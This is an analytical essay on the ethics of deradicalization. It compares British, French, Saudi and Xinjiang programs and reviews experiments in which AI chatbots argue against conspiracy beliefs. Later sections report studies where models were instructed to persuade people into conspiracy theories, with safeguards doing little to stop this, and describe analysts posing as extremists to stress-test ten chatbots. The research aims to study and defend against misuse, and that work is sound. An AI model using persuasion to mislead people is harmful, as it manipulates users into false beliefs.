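- **Manipulation** is influence that works by hiding its aim or by exploiting weaknesses in a person's reasoning.
- **Coercion** is influence through force, or through threats that make refusal too costly.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, divides the subject in nearly the same way, but reserves "manipulation" for covert influence. The definition above also covers a recruiter who is open about his aim but waits until a boy is drunk and lonely before making his case.

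One program can use several of these methods. Proast's fine coerces a man into attending church, where the preacher may persuade him rationally or manipulate him. Each method needs its own justification. A court sentence might justify making someone attend a session, but it would not justify lying to him there.

Rational persuasion is often hard to distinguish from manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of AI risks by more than 100 experts, puts "influence and manipulation" under a single heading. Jones and Bergen think there may be no clear line between persuasion and manipulation in many cases, such as when someone uses facts selectively.

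Suppose a counsellor gives Jonas, who left his neo-Nazi group but kept its ideas about race, five true facts about immigration that count against the group's ideology. The counsellor leaves out two other facts that the group likes to quote. If Jonas knows that the counsellor is arguing for one side, as a juror knows that a defence lawyer is, he can allow for this and look up the rest. This is rational persuasion. If the counsellor calls the five facts a complete and neutral summary, he is hiding his aim and manipulating Jonas with the same facts. In a locked centre with no other books, even an honest description would not help Jonas much, because he could not find out what the counsellor left out.

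Suppose a counsellor tries to frighten Marco, who joined an extremist group for the fights, by telling him about a man who went back to his old comrades after prison and was dead within a month. The story is true, but it happened to only one man in 500. Someone in real danger ought to be frightened, but a vivid story can make a rare event feel common, and a counsellor who relies on this effect is exploiting a weakness in Marco's reasoning.

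One way to check whether the counsellor has manipulated Marco is to imagine him saying that this happened to one man in 500, and that he is telling the story because he wants Marco to take the danger seriously. If the story would no longer influence Marco once he knew the number, the counsellor has manipulated him.

The same check distinguishes two real programs. EXIT-Germany hid the purpose of the T-shirts it gave out at a far-right festival, but only until the first wash, so an owner knew the purpose by the time he was considering the offer of help. In the Saudi program, clerics tell prisoners that they do not work for the interior ministry, although the ministry runs the committee that sends them. The prisoners are misled throughout the conversation, and some would surely weigh the clerics' arguments differently if they knew of the connection.

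### The case for deradicalization

Suppose a state wants to change the beliefs of a man whom a court has convicted of planning a terrorist attack. A good case for doing so needs five premises:

1. The man threatens serious harm to other people.
2. His beliefs contribute to the threat.
3. Changing those beliefs would lower the threat.
4. The program's methods respect his own judgement.
5. Nothing milder would protect people as well.

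If all five are true, it is hard to see what he could complain about. People can reasonably dispute each of them.

Officials who want to change someone's beliefs because he poses a threat have to predict what he will do, and they may use his opinions as their evidence. The reasoning is then circular, because they infer the threat from his beliefs and use it to justify changing them. Everyone who shared his opinions would qualify for the program, although hardly any of them will ever attack anyone. A state can avoid this by requiring evidence of something he has done, such as a conviction or concrete preparations. It will then miss some people who have not yet done anything, and one of them may kill someone. But a state that won't accept that risk will have to correct the opinions of hundreds of harmless people for every attacker it stops.

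**The contribution of belief.** Support for violence barely distinguishes violent extremists from other extremists, so ideology may usually be the wrong thing to treat. This is a good objection to sending every extremist to the same course, but whether to treat a particular person's ideology depends on whether his own beliefs contribute to what he does. They probably do for Clayton Waagner, who threatened abortion clinics out of conviction, and probably don't for Marco. Someone therefore has to assess each person, and must be free to conclude that his beliefs are not the problem. Ideally, the assessor would not work for the program, because the program needs participants.

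No good study has measured how much counselling lowers the risk that someone returns to terrorism, so its defenders are relying on a guess. They can reply that a modest program needs only a modest effect. Suppose counselling lowered that risk from 4 percent to 3 percent. The state would have to counsel 100 people to prevent one of them from relapsing. At an hour a week for two years, that would take about 10,400 hours of the participants' time, which many people would consider reasonable for preventing a terrorist offence. If the state instead kept each participant in prison for an extra year to finish the course, they would serve 100 extra years in total, and 99 of those years would be served by people for whom the course made no difference.

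Locke allowed rulers to argue with people because everybody may do so. However, a prisoner who disagrees with an official may risk another year in prison, whereas disagreeing with a neighbour risks only some unpleasantness. If the state's power affects every conversation, no method it uses in custody can fully respect the prisoner's judgement. The best reply is to keep counselling separate from decisions about release, but this would work only if the prisoner believed they were separate, and it would be foolish of him to believe that after a few years in a police state.

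Some critics would also say that the state should not argue about politics or religion with adults who haven't asked. But governments routinely argue with the public through health campaigns and election leaflets, which people can ignore. Requiring someone to listen takes away some of their time and privacy, so the state needs a justification for it that it doesn't need for a leaflet.

A state could supervise an extremist's behaviour and leave his beliefs alone. Faith Matters' *TACT Offender Resettlement Report* (2018), which concerns people convicted under Britain's terrorism laws, warns that changing behaviour is different from changing belief and less complex. A flat, a job and a ban on meeting old comrades may be enough. But supervision is not always clearly milder than trying to change his beliefs. He might much prefer a year of weekly talks with an imam to ten years of wearing a GPS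 tag, even though the tag would leave his opinions alone. If both would protect the public equally well, the state should let him choose, because he is the best judge of which he would rather put up with.

All five premises are true of a few people, most of whom have already been violent or tried to be. Even the first is not true of Dieter, the 70-year-old who has believed in his group's ideology for decades without hurting anyone or helping anyone who did. Anyone may tell him he is wrong, but the state has no good reason to make him listen.

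### Five tests

People who want to judge a program can turn this argument into five questions.

1. **What does the program target?** It may aim to stop violence, along with the belief that violence is justified, or it may aim at a wider set of political and religious opinions. The wider the target, the more likely it is that the government is mistaken about some of them.
2. **Did the person consent?** His agreement counts for little if the state got it by threatening to withhold something he was owed.
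3. **What methods does the program use?** Rational persuasion passes, while manipulation and coercion need a special justification that they rarely have.
4. **Who runs the program, and can anyone challenge them?** A participant should be able to take a complaint to a court or some other body that the program does not control, and outsiders should be able to inspect it.
5. **Can the person leave with his beliefs unchanged?** He should be able to finish his sentence, or walk out if he has none, while still disagreeing with everything he has heard.

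Some of the five answers matter more than others, so they can't be added up into a score. Requiring a convicted bomber to attend counselling without his consent could still be a fair part of his sentence if the program did well on the other tests. A program that no one can leave without changing their beliefs is much harder to excuse, because the threat of being kept there backs every argument the counsellor makes.

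Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to hold a religion or belief of their choice. It allows limits only on how people manifest their religion or beliefs. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

### How "extremism" widens

A program that starts with a narrow target may widen it over time. Officials have good reason to list too many people as extremists, because they can expect an inquiry if they miss a future attacker but usually hear nothing more if they list a harmless person. Vague definitions make this easier. In 2011 the British government defined extremism as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values", which requires no connection to violence.

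In late 2019, counter-terrorism police in south-east England produced a guide to help teachers and others recognise young people who might be drawn into extremism. Besides neo-Nazi and Islamist groups, the guide listed Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that blocks roads and is committed to non-violence. Courts can punish its members when they break the law, but keeping the roads clear doesn't require changing their views on the climate. When The Guardian reported on the guide in January 2020, the police called the listing an error of judgement and withdrew the guide.

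A teenager whose teacher followed the guide might have had an uncomfortable conversation and a referral that his parents could decline. The mistake also lasted only a few weeks after the guide came into use, because a newspaper was free to print the story. But Extinction Rebellion had many sympathisers in the press, and a small, unpopular religious group might have stayed on the list much longer.

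The category widened much further in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) reports relatives' accounts that people were held in what state media called "counter extremism training centers" for reasons such as travelling abroad.

The Chinese government's own account shows how a campaign against violence can expand to cover ordinary customs. *Vocational Education and Training in Xinjiang* (2019), a State Council Information Office white paper defending the training centres, begins with bombings and assassinations. It then argues that extremists spread their influence by persuading people to reject modern science, the Chinese language and vocational training. The results it lists include helping people to shed "outdated conventions and customs" and to adapt their food, clothing, weddings and funerals to modern society. If officials can treat the way a family holds a funeral as a sign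 of extremism, they can find such signs in almost any household.

British police and Chinese officials both made bad lists that treated opinions or habits as signs of danger. Chinese officials detained people on the basis of theirs, and people in Xinjiang, unlike people in Britain, had no newspaper or court that could make the government withdraw it.

### The claim that Xinjiang's centres match Western programs

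Chinese officials say their centres are an ordinary example of what other countries do. The State Council Information Office calls them "similar to efforts by other countries and regions" and describes several foreign programs without naming the countries. In *Embassy spokesperson's remarks on The Times' article which slanders Xinjiang* (2021), the Chinese Embassy in the UK says the centres are schools and are "no different from" Britain's Desistance and Disengagement Programme or "the de-radicalization centres in France".

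The comparison with Britain has some merit. The Home Office's *Fact sheet* (2019) states that the British program tries to move people away from "terrorist ideology and ways of thinking" as well as from terrorism. Some people have to attend. HM Inspectorate of Probation records that the program also covers people under special restrictions for suspected terrorists, who need not have been convicted of any crime. According to the Home Office, the program in prisons also takes people convicted of crimes other than terrorism if they may present a terrorist risk.

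The embassy did not name the French centres. It may have meant the one at Pontourny, which France had abandoned years earlier. Like the Xinjiang centres, Pontourny was meant for people who were not facing prosecution.

| Test | British program | Pontourny | Xinjiang centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Terrorism and the ideology behind it | Signs of jihadist radicalization | "Extremism", including customs and everyday religious practice |
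| Consent | Some people volunteer and others must attend | Residents agreed to come | Police and courts sent people, some of whom had the choice of prosecution |
| Methods | Mentoring and argument, with penalties for missing appointments | Classes and counselling | Lessons, forced confession and, by many accounts, torture |
| Who can challenge it | Courts, inspectors, inquests and the press | Parliament and the press | Nobody independent of the authorities |
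| Leaving unchanged | Possible, though opinions may affect how officials rate the risk | Possible at any time | Not possible without pretending |

Most entries for Xinjiang rely on leaked documents and testimony from former detainees, which the Chinese government rejects. But its own white paper is enough to show that the centres differ from the British program on several of the tests.

The white paper describes three kinds of trainee. Some had taken part in extremist activities that were "not serious enough to constitute a crime", and the police dealt with them before they went to a centre. Others had posed a real danger without causing harm, and prosecutors let them off if they confessed, repented and were willing to be trained. The rest had finished prison sentences, but officials still considered them a threat, and they were the only group whose placement needed a court's approval. According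 to the Home Office's *Factsheet* (2025), the British program exists to manage people "who have been involved in terrorism or terrorism related activity".

It is hard to judge how willing the trainees who avoided prosecution were. If a man had helped to plan an attack, a course in place of a trial could be a generous offer, but if he had only shared a religious video, the state was threatening him with a prosecution it had no right to bring. The white paper contains no individual cases or numbers, so it is impossible to tell from it how many trainees were in each position.

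On when trainees can leave, the white paper states that they receive certificates of completion "when the trainees reach the expected criteria". It also denies that the centres have ever tried to change anyone's religious beliefs. Yet one of the four subjects they teach is deradicalization, which includes lessons on how extremism contradicts religious doctrine, and trainees may not take part in religious activities while they live there. A trainee who thought the official doctrine wrong would have had to keep quiet about it or stay longer. By contrast, a British offender meets the requirement to see his mentor by attending, even if he tells the mentor every week that the mentor is wrong.

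China Leadership Monitor reports that officials closed the centres sometime in 2019. The closure doesn't make the comparison with Britain any more accurate, since the claim was about how the centres worked while open.

The British and Xinjiang programs differ in how people come to attend and in what happens to those who are not convinced. The embassy's comparison seems most plausible when only the content of the sessions is considered, since a British mentor and a teacher in Xinjiang might both discuss religion and job applications. Democracy does not guarantee that the differences will last. If Britain began to hold people after their sentences until a mentor approved of their opinions, the embassy would have a much stronger case.

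## Experiments with AI that argues against people's beliefs

Chatbot experiments isolate the effect of argument on belief better than prison programs do, because participants only talk or read and have little to gain by pretending to be persuaded. But these participants are very different from the prisoners in those programs.

### A debunking dialogue step by step

Most of this research follows a procedure from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Many psychologists think that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy a need for control, certainty or belonging, which would mean that evidence should make little difference. Costello and his colleagues suspected that evidence had failed because it was too general. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may address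 neither person's reasons.

Suppose Jonas, the former neo-Nazi, signs up for an experiment of this kind.

1. He writes that a secret elite runs the banks, and explains what convinced him.
2. An AI model condenses his answer into one statement. He rates his confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true), and chooses 80.
3. The software assigns him at random to a conversation about his theory or to one about something unrelated.
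4. If he gets the conversation about his theory, the model already has his reasons and his rating, along with instructions to persuade him that he is wrong. They go back and forth three times, which takes about eight minutes.
5. He rates the same statement again.
6. The researchers ask him for another rating weeks or months later.

The unrelated conversation is necessary because ratings drift. Someone who chooses 80 may choose 77 ten minutes later without having heard any argument. If ratings fall by 15 points after debunking and by two after a chat about cats and dogs, the debunking accounts for 13 of the 15 points.

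In the first of the two 2024 experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. Both are drops of roughly 20 percent from people's initial level of belief. The researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. In September 2026 they corrected the study's public data archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of the 2,190 first reported, but they still show a drop of about 20 percent that persisted for two months.

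A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the claims made by the model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, as true, 0.8 percent as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The public can now use a version of the system, DebunkBot, which runs on Google's Gemini. Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that some teachers have brought it into their classrooms.

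The model weakened people's belief in their theories, but most people did not abandon them. In the first experiment, nearly three-quarters of the people it argued with still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false. The other 27 percent ended below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. A typical drop would take Jonas from 80 to 64.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

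Jonas's old group would have taught him several conspiracy theories about Jews, though it probably cared little about who shot John F. Kennedy. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues ran an experiment on antisemitic theories, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism. The participants were 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six theories, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others talked to it about working from home. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

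Belief fell by 13.1 points more after debunking than after the conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than after the bare statement that the belief was dangerous. The statement therefore reduced belief by only about four points more than the working-from-home conversation did. Rabb and colleagues take this as evidence that people weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because the statement made the researchers' opinion equally clear. This argument is good but incomplete, since someone may feel more obliged to concede a point after a long, polite conversation than after reading a warning.

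The participants' answers also help explain why a standard leaflet would struggle. In the study, 112 participants wrote about the "Great Replacement", the theory that someone is deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. About 60 percent of their supporting claims were each made by only one person. A counsellor would need to know an enormous amount to answer all of them, and a cleric trained in one religion's texts would know very little of it.

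Roughly five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered again, and Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49 percent of the original effect remained. The debunking group's average rating was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so about 80 percent of that group's drop persisted. The researchers attribute most of the lost effect to the control group, whose ratings had also fallen by then. The 2024 study found almost no fading after twice as long, so it is uncertain how long such changes usually last.

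The conversations had less effect on the people a deradicalization program would most want to reach, namely the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in the antisemitic theories as a whole and those who liked Jews least.

Participants also rated how favourably they saw Jews, and on average the debunking did not change these ratings. But among the 266 who had started on the unfavourable side of the scale, ratings rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. By one estimate, about half of that gain remained after a month, but a direct comparison of the groups at that point found no significant difference. Correcting a claim about what Jews do therefore seems to have slightly improved how some people felt about them, at least for a while.

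### Conspiracy theories that are a few days old

An AI model can argue against conspiracy theories about the moon landing because people have spent decades collecting the evidence. Just after a shooting, there is hardly any evidence, but rumours of a plot still spread. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which Americans who suspected a conspiracy talked with versions of Gemini. The first had 472 participants and was run within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. The second had 1,042 participants and was run within days of the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

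Compared with the control group, the conversations lowered belief by 7.0 points more after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points more after Kirk's killing. These effects are about half as large as those for older theories. But the conversations still lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more, respectively, than a sheet listing 15 checked facts about the event.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about the shooting, the model relied less on evidence than it does with old theories. It more often urged people to wait, remember how much was still unknown and check their sources. That advice is sound, but it supports being less certain of everything, including the official account. The conversations did not significantly raise people's trust in that account.

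A model can also produce confident but false answers about recent events. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model's output included the false claim that he had not been murdered, presumably because its training data predated his death. This error could strengthen the suspicions of someone who already believed there was a cover-up.

The researchers also tested whether debunking one conspiracy theory makes people less likely to believe the next. Two months after the Trump experiment, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property. People who had received the debunking were less likely than the others to think that the truth about this incident would stay hidden. But the Kirk conversations made no significant difference to what people believed about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later, so it is too early to say that the scepticism carries over to new events.

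### Whether facts or friendliness change minds

Several features of these conversations could explain their effect. The model gives people facts, but its replies are also polite and long, it can keep going without tiring, and people may think a machine is impartial. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 people.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
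|---|---|
| Standard debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of September 11. These changed people's beliefs much less. When asked what had persuaded them, most people whose belief had fallen mentioned facts and logic.

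The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so politeness or apparent neutrality may still help a little. The instruction to avoid facts removed several things at once, including sources and precise detail, so it is unclear which mattered most.

The version in which people knew the AI's aim bears on whether the AI persuaded people or manipulated them, because influence that depends on hiding its purpose should weaken once people know that purpose. In this version, belief fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9, a difference small enough to be chance. This is encouraging, but it shows only that a debunking AI can persuade people while being open about its aim. A particular deployer may still prefer not to disclose it.

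In a second experiment, 903 people used GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in any of these studies. Belief fell by about 13 points more than in the control group, so the effect has persisted across several generations of models. Another group read a single message that answered their own reasons, with no chance to reply, and it produced an estimated 79 percent of the effect. A chatbot apparently needs no relationship with people to shift their ratings, but the mentors in the Australian program for convicted terrorists were trying to change far more than a rating, and they spent months earning a client's trust before much changed.

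### Who people think is speaking

Saudi detainees distrusted clerics whom they took for servants of the government. An AI model might have an advantage over such clerics if people trust it because it isn't human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Both groups were actually talking to an AI model.

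The label made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by about five. In comments afterwards, 45 percent of the participants who were told they were talking to an expert wrote as though they had talked to a person, and 21 percent suspected an AI. The result was the same when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI.

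Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with theories about COVID-19. They expected the AI label to make the chatbot more persuasive, but it made it less persuasive. Belief fell by 7.9 points more than in the control group when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points more when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People also judged the supposed human to be more neutral.

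Part of that gap may come from which participants the researchers excluded. They removed 87 people who suspected that their human partner wasn't human, but didn't remove similar people from the AI group. People that suspicious may also be hard to persuade. The excluded participants did not differ from the rest in age, education or initial belief, which reduces this concern but doesn't rule it out. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health is more personal than most conspiracy topics and that the public has become warier of chatbots.

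Neither study supports the idea that people change their minds because they revere AI. If Ballot and colleagues are right, an organisation that wanted the larger effect would have to lie to people about who they were talking to.

Suspicion of a particular AI system reduces its influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, for example about rent control or trade deficits. Before the conversation, some read that the model's training data favoured the opposing party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leading politicians. Their beliefs changed 28 percent less than those of people who got no warning. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest in the conversation.

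Almost three-quarters of the effect remained after a warning that took a minute to read. None of these experiments shows how much would remain for a member of an extremist group, who may have heard for years from people he trusts that technology companies belong to the enemy.

### The same method in reverse

All the results described so far come from models instructed to argue against dubious beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite instruction. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half.

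In the first experiment, which used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. With the ordinary public version, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9, so the safeguards of the time did practically nothing to stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories.

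This complicates the finding that facts are what persuade people. People in a ten-minute conversation cannot check most of what they hear, so they respond to whatever looks like good evidence. That is a sensible way to form beliefs when the evidence is good, but it misleads them when the model invents or distorts evidence. People rated the misleading version as more cooperative and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. User satisfaction is therefore not evidence that a system is changing beliefs in the right direction.

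In the third experiment, both versions of the model had instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.2 points, but the increase in belief from promoting a theory shrank to 4.8 points. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not really do so. In these, it often began by defending the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts.

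A rise of 4.8 points still shows that true statements can mislead. The model could pick out suspicious details and leave out the context, leading people to the wrong conclusion. A counsellor could do the same by presenting a few convenient facts as the whole story. Fact-checking each sentence would turn up few errors.

Arguing for the truth had some other advantages. In the first experiment, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 percent of the people the model argued out of a theory, but in only 8 percent of those it argued into one. Everyone in the second group then had another conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims. Their belief dropped by 17.7 points, to below its level before the experiment. Because the researchers rightly corrected the false beliefs immediately, nobody knows whether those beliefs would have lasted two months, as the effects of debunking did.

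The participants had also started out unsure. The experiments show that a model can persuade undecided people in either direction about equally well, but they don't show whether it can turn a firm sceptic into a believer.

### People who argue back

An average fall of 12 points can include people who didn't move at all and people who became more convinced. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read the transcripts from the 2024 study and report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that the people most invested in a theory often resisted. One told the model, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Some thought it naive for trusting official sources, and some said that liberals had programmed it.

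Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may strengthen the beliefs of people who resist, and that a bad experience with one chatbot may put them off chatbots altogether. The transcripts show anger, which isn't the same as a stronger belief, so whether beliefs grow stronger still needs to be investigated. They also argue that ratings taken before and after a conversation can't show what happened in it. A short instruction produced thousands of different conversations. Without being told to, the model often asked open questions and repeated people's views back to them, as a trained counsellor would.

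Other people drop out. In the experiment after the Trump shooting, 32 people left the debunking group before the end, compared with three from a group about half as large that discussed cats and dogs. The researchers counted them as unchanged, so the averages already allow for them. But an experiment needs people to stay for only a few minutes, whereas a program might need them to come back for months.

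*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), a small master's thesis study, found no effect. It had 15 people discuss whether fraud had decided the 2020 American presidential election and 10 others discuss the best genre of music. The median change was zero on every measure in both groups. Conway concludes that short factual rebuttals rarely shift beliefs rooted in distrust or party identity.

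Fifteen people are too few to support that conclusion. If belief had fallen by 30 points in three of them and stayed the same in the rest, the median change would still have been zero, although the average fall would have been six points. In the much larger 2024 study, belief that fraud had decided the same election fell 10.6 points more than in the control group. Still, Conway's result illustrates that the typical person's belief may change less than the average.

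### What a lower rating is worth

The participants in these experiments were members of the public who had signed up for online studies and were not looking for help with their beliefs. Costello and colleagues note that, in the experiments that tested the role of facts, people enrolled without knowing the subject was conspiracy theories, and few dropped out once they knew. But people who think universities are involved in the conspiracy are unlikely to answer university surveys, and none of these studies recruited members of violent groups.

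The studies do contain some evidence about people with firmer commitments. Among those who called their theory extremely important to how they saw the world, the 2024 conversations lowered belief by 5.8 points more than the control conversations, about a third to a half of the overall effect. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, debunking lowered belief by 7.3 points among people who said that most of those close to them shared it. Many psychologists would have predicted a smaller effect. But the result may not hold for people in groups that punish traitors, who risk more by changing their minds than someone whose friends doubt the moon landing.

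The experiments also measured almost no behavior. The 2024 study found changes in what people said they intended to do. Only the experiment after Kirk's killing came close to the main concern of deradicalization programs. In it, Costello and colleagues asked participants how justified it was for their own side to use violence, threats or harassment. The debunking conversation made no difference to their answers. Average support was about 12 on a scale from 0 to 100 in both the debunking group and the group that discussed cats and dogs, so it had little room to fall.

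That result doesn't show whether debunking can reduce support for violence. Testing that would require participants who already approve of violence.

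## AI tools for people drawn to extremism

The participants in the debunking experiments were ordinary survey-takers, but several organisations are now building or testing AI tools for people who may be drawn to violence. The phrase "deradicalization chatbot" can refer to three different jobs:

- **Detection** means recognising from what someone writes that he may be moving towards extremism or violence.
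- **Referral** means putting him in touch with a person who can help.
- **Argument** means trying to change his beliefs in the conversation itself.

AI tools for people drawn to extremism can detect them, refer them to help, or argue with them, and a company could offer any one of these without the others. Suppose Emil, who is 17, tells a chatbot that immigrants have ruined his town and that somebody ought to do something about it. Flagging his message is detection, though the flag may be wrong. Giving him the number of an exit program is referral, and disputing what he wrote about immigrants is argument.

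### ThroughLine

ThroughLine, a small New Zealand company, handles crisis referrals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When their systems detect that a user may be at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine finds a nearby service from a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. In *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, Kaye (2026) reported for Reuters in April that ThroughLine's founder, the former youth worker Elliot Taylor, also wanted to cover violent extremism.

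The new tool would probably combine referral to mental health services with a chatbot trained to respond to people who show signs of extremism. That makes it mainly a referral tool, although the chatbot might also argue with users, depending on its training. ThroughLine was discussing the project with the Christchurch Call, an initiative that governments and technology companies joined after a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. An adviser to the Call hoped to offer the tool to parents and gaming forum moderators, who would use it because they were worried about someone else.

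Kaye's article originally opened with the claim that ChatGPT users with extremist tendencies "will be" directed to this support. Reuters later changed this to "could be directed in the future", which is more accurate because ThroughLine was testing the technology but had set no release date, and OpenAI confirmed only that it works with ThroughLine. Nobody seems to have reported a launch since.

Taylor had not decided whether the tool should alert the authorities to dangerous users, but he objected to chatbots that simply end the conversation, because then nobody learns about the crisis and the person may still have no support. Months before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI banned the killer's account but did not tell the police, despite recommendations from its own safety team, according to Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations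 Involving Radicalization to Violence?* The failure came after OpenAI had detected the problem account. This case alone does not show that companies should report everyone their software flags.

### Half a million false alarms

A hypothetical example shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 5,000 of them (one in 20,000) are moving towards violence. Suppose also that a detector catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of everyone else.

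| | Moving towards violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | about 500,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | about 99.5 million |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged users are moving towards violence. The rest might include novelists, students writing essays about the Islamic State group, and a mother asking about her son's new friends. For even half of the flagged users to be moving towards violence, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 25,000 ordinary users.

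The harm from these mistakes depends on what the company does next. If it shows each flagged user a hotline number, half a million people may be puzzled or offended, but they can ignore it. If an employee reads each flagged conversation for ten minutes, the company needs 84,000 hours of reading, or about 50 full-time staff, and strangers see half a million private chats. If the company tells the police, the police will have to investigate 125 harmless people for every dangerous one. Police in Xinjiang used their software's lists to detain people, which requires a much lower error rate than showing a hotline number.

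A second check by human reviewers would help. Suppose they recognise 80 percent of the genuine cases and clear 95 percent of the others. They would pass on 3,200 genuine cases and about 25,000 harmless people, so roughly one in nine would be genuine. But the two checks together would miss 1,800 of the original 5,000 genuine cases. The second check would also help less if the reviewers made the same mistakes as the software, and a violent short story might fool both.

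Real detectors may do worse than this. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026; P/CVE means preventing and countering violent extremism) reports that false positives are common and that most systems classify posts rather than people. One angry post is weak evidence about the person who wrote it. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) adds that generic categories such as "violent extremist content" blur the differences in language and symbols between groups.

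### Families who ask for help

A tool can avoid most false alarms if it responds only to people who seek it out. CAPRI, a French organisation founded in 2015, helps families who fear that a relative, often a child, is radicalizing. Its educators and psychologists try to get the family talking again. *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* (Champion, 2026) describes CAPRI's chatbot, which draws on anonymised records of past requests, research and official guides. The chatbot gives relatives information and refers them to services, and does not argue with anyone's extremist beliefs.

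CAPRI's chatbot does not diagnose anyone, and it refers users to the appropriate service when a situation needs professional assessment. CAPRI also anonymizes the conversations. The rule against diagnosis seems especially important. If a father wrote that his daughter had started wearing a headscarf and the chatbot answered that she was radicalizing, that answer could cause the family breakdown that CAPRI exists to prevent.

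About 50 people use the chatbot each month, and CAPRI estimates that a fifth of them, only about ten people, need help. That proportion is far higher than the hypothetical detector's, although needing help is a much looser standard than moving towards violence. Like an exit hotline, the chatbot has few false alarms because it reaches only people who are already worried.

### How ordinary chatbots respond

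Emil was talking to an ordinary chatbot that wasn't built for deradicalization. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published in July, tested how ten widely available chatbots respond to people like him. Six were general-purpose systems, three were AI companions designed to act as friends or partners, and the tenth was Arya, from Gab, a social network that far-right extremists use.

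Two analysts posed as users and talked separately with each chatbot about Jews, women or migrants. They played a curious person with a grievance, a convinced extremist and an extremist who wanted to act. Each conversation began with two prepared messages and ran for ten exchanges, and the conversations produced 1,800 replies in all. The analysts classified each reply and scored its risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

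| Chatbot | Average risk | Replies scored 4 or 5, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok | 1.3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | 2 |
| Character.ai (companion) | 1.6 | 5 |
| Llama, through Meta AI | 1.8 | 3 |
| Gemini | 1.9 | 14 |
| Replika (companion) | 2.2 | 6 |
| Nomi (companion) | 2.2 | 22 |
| Arya | 4.2 | 162 |

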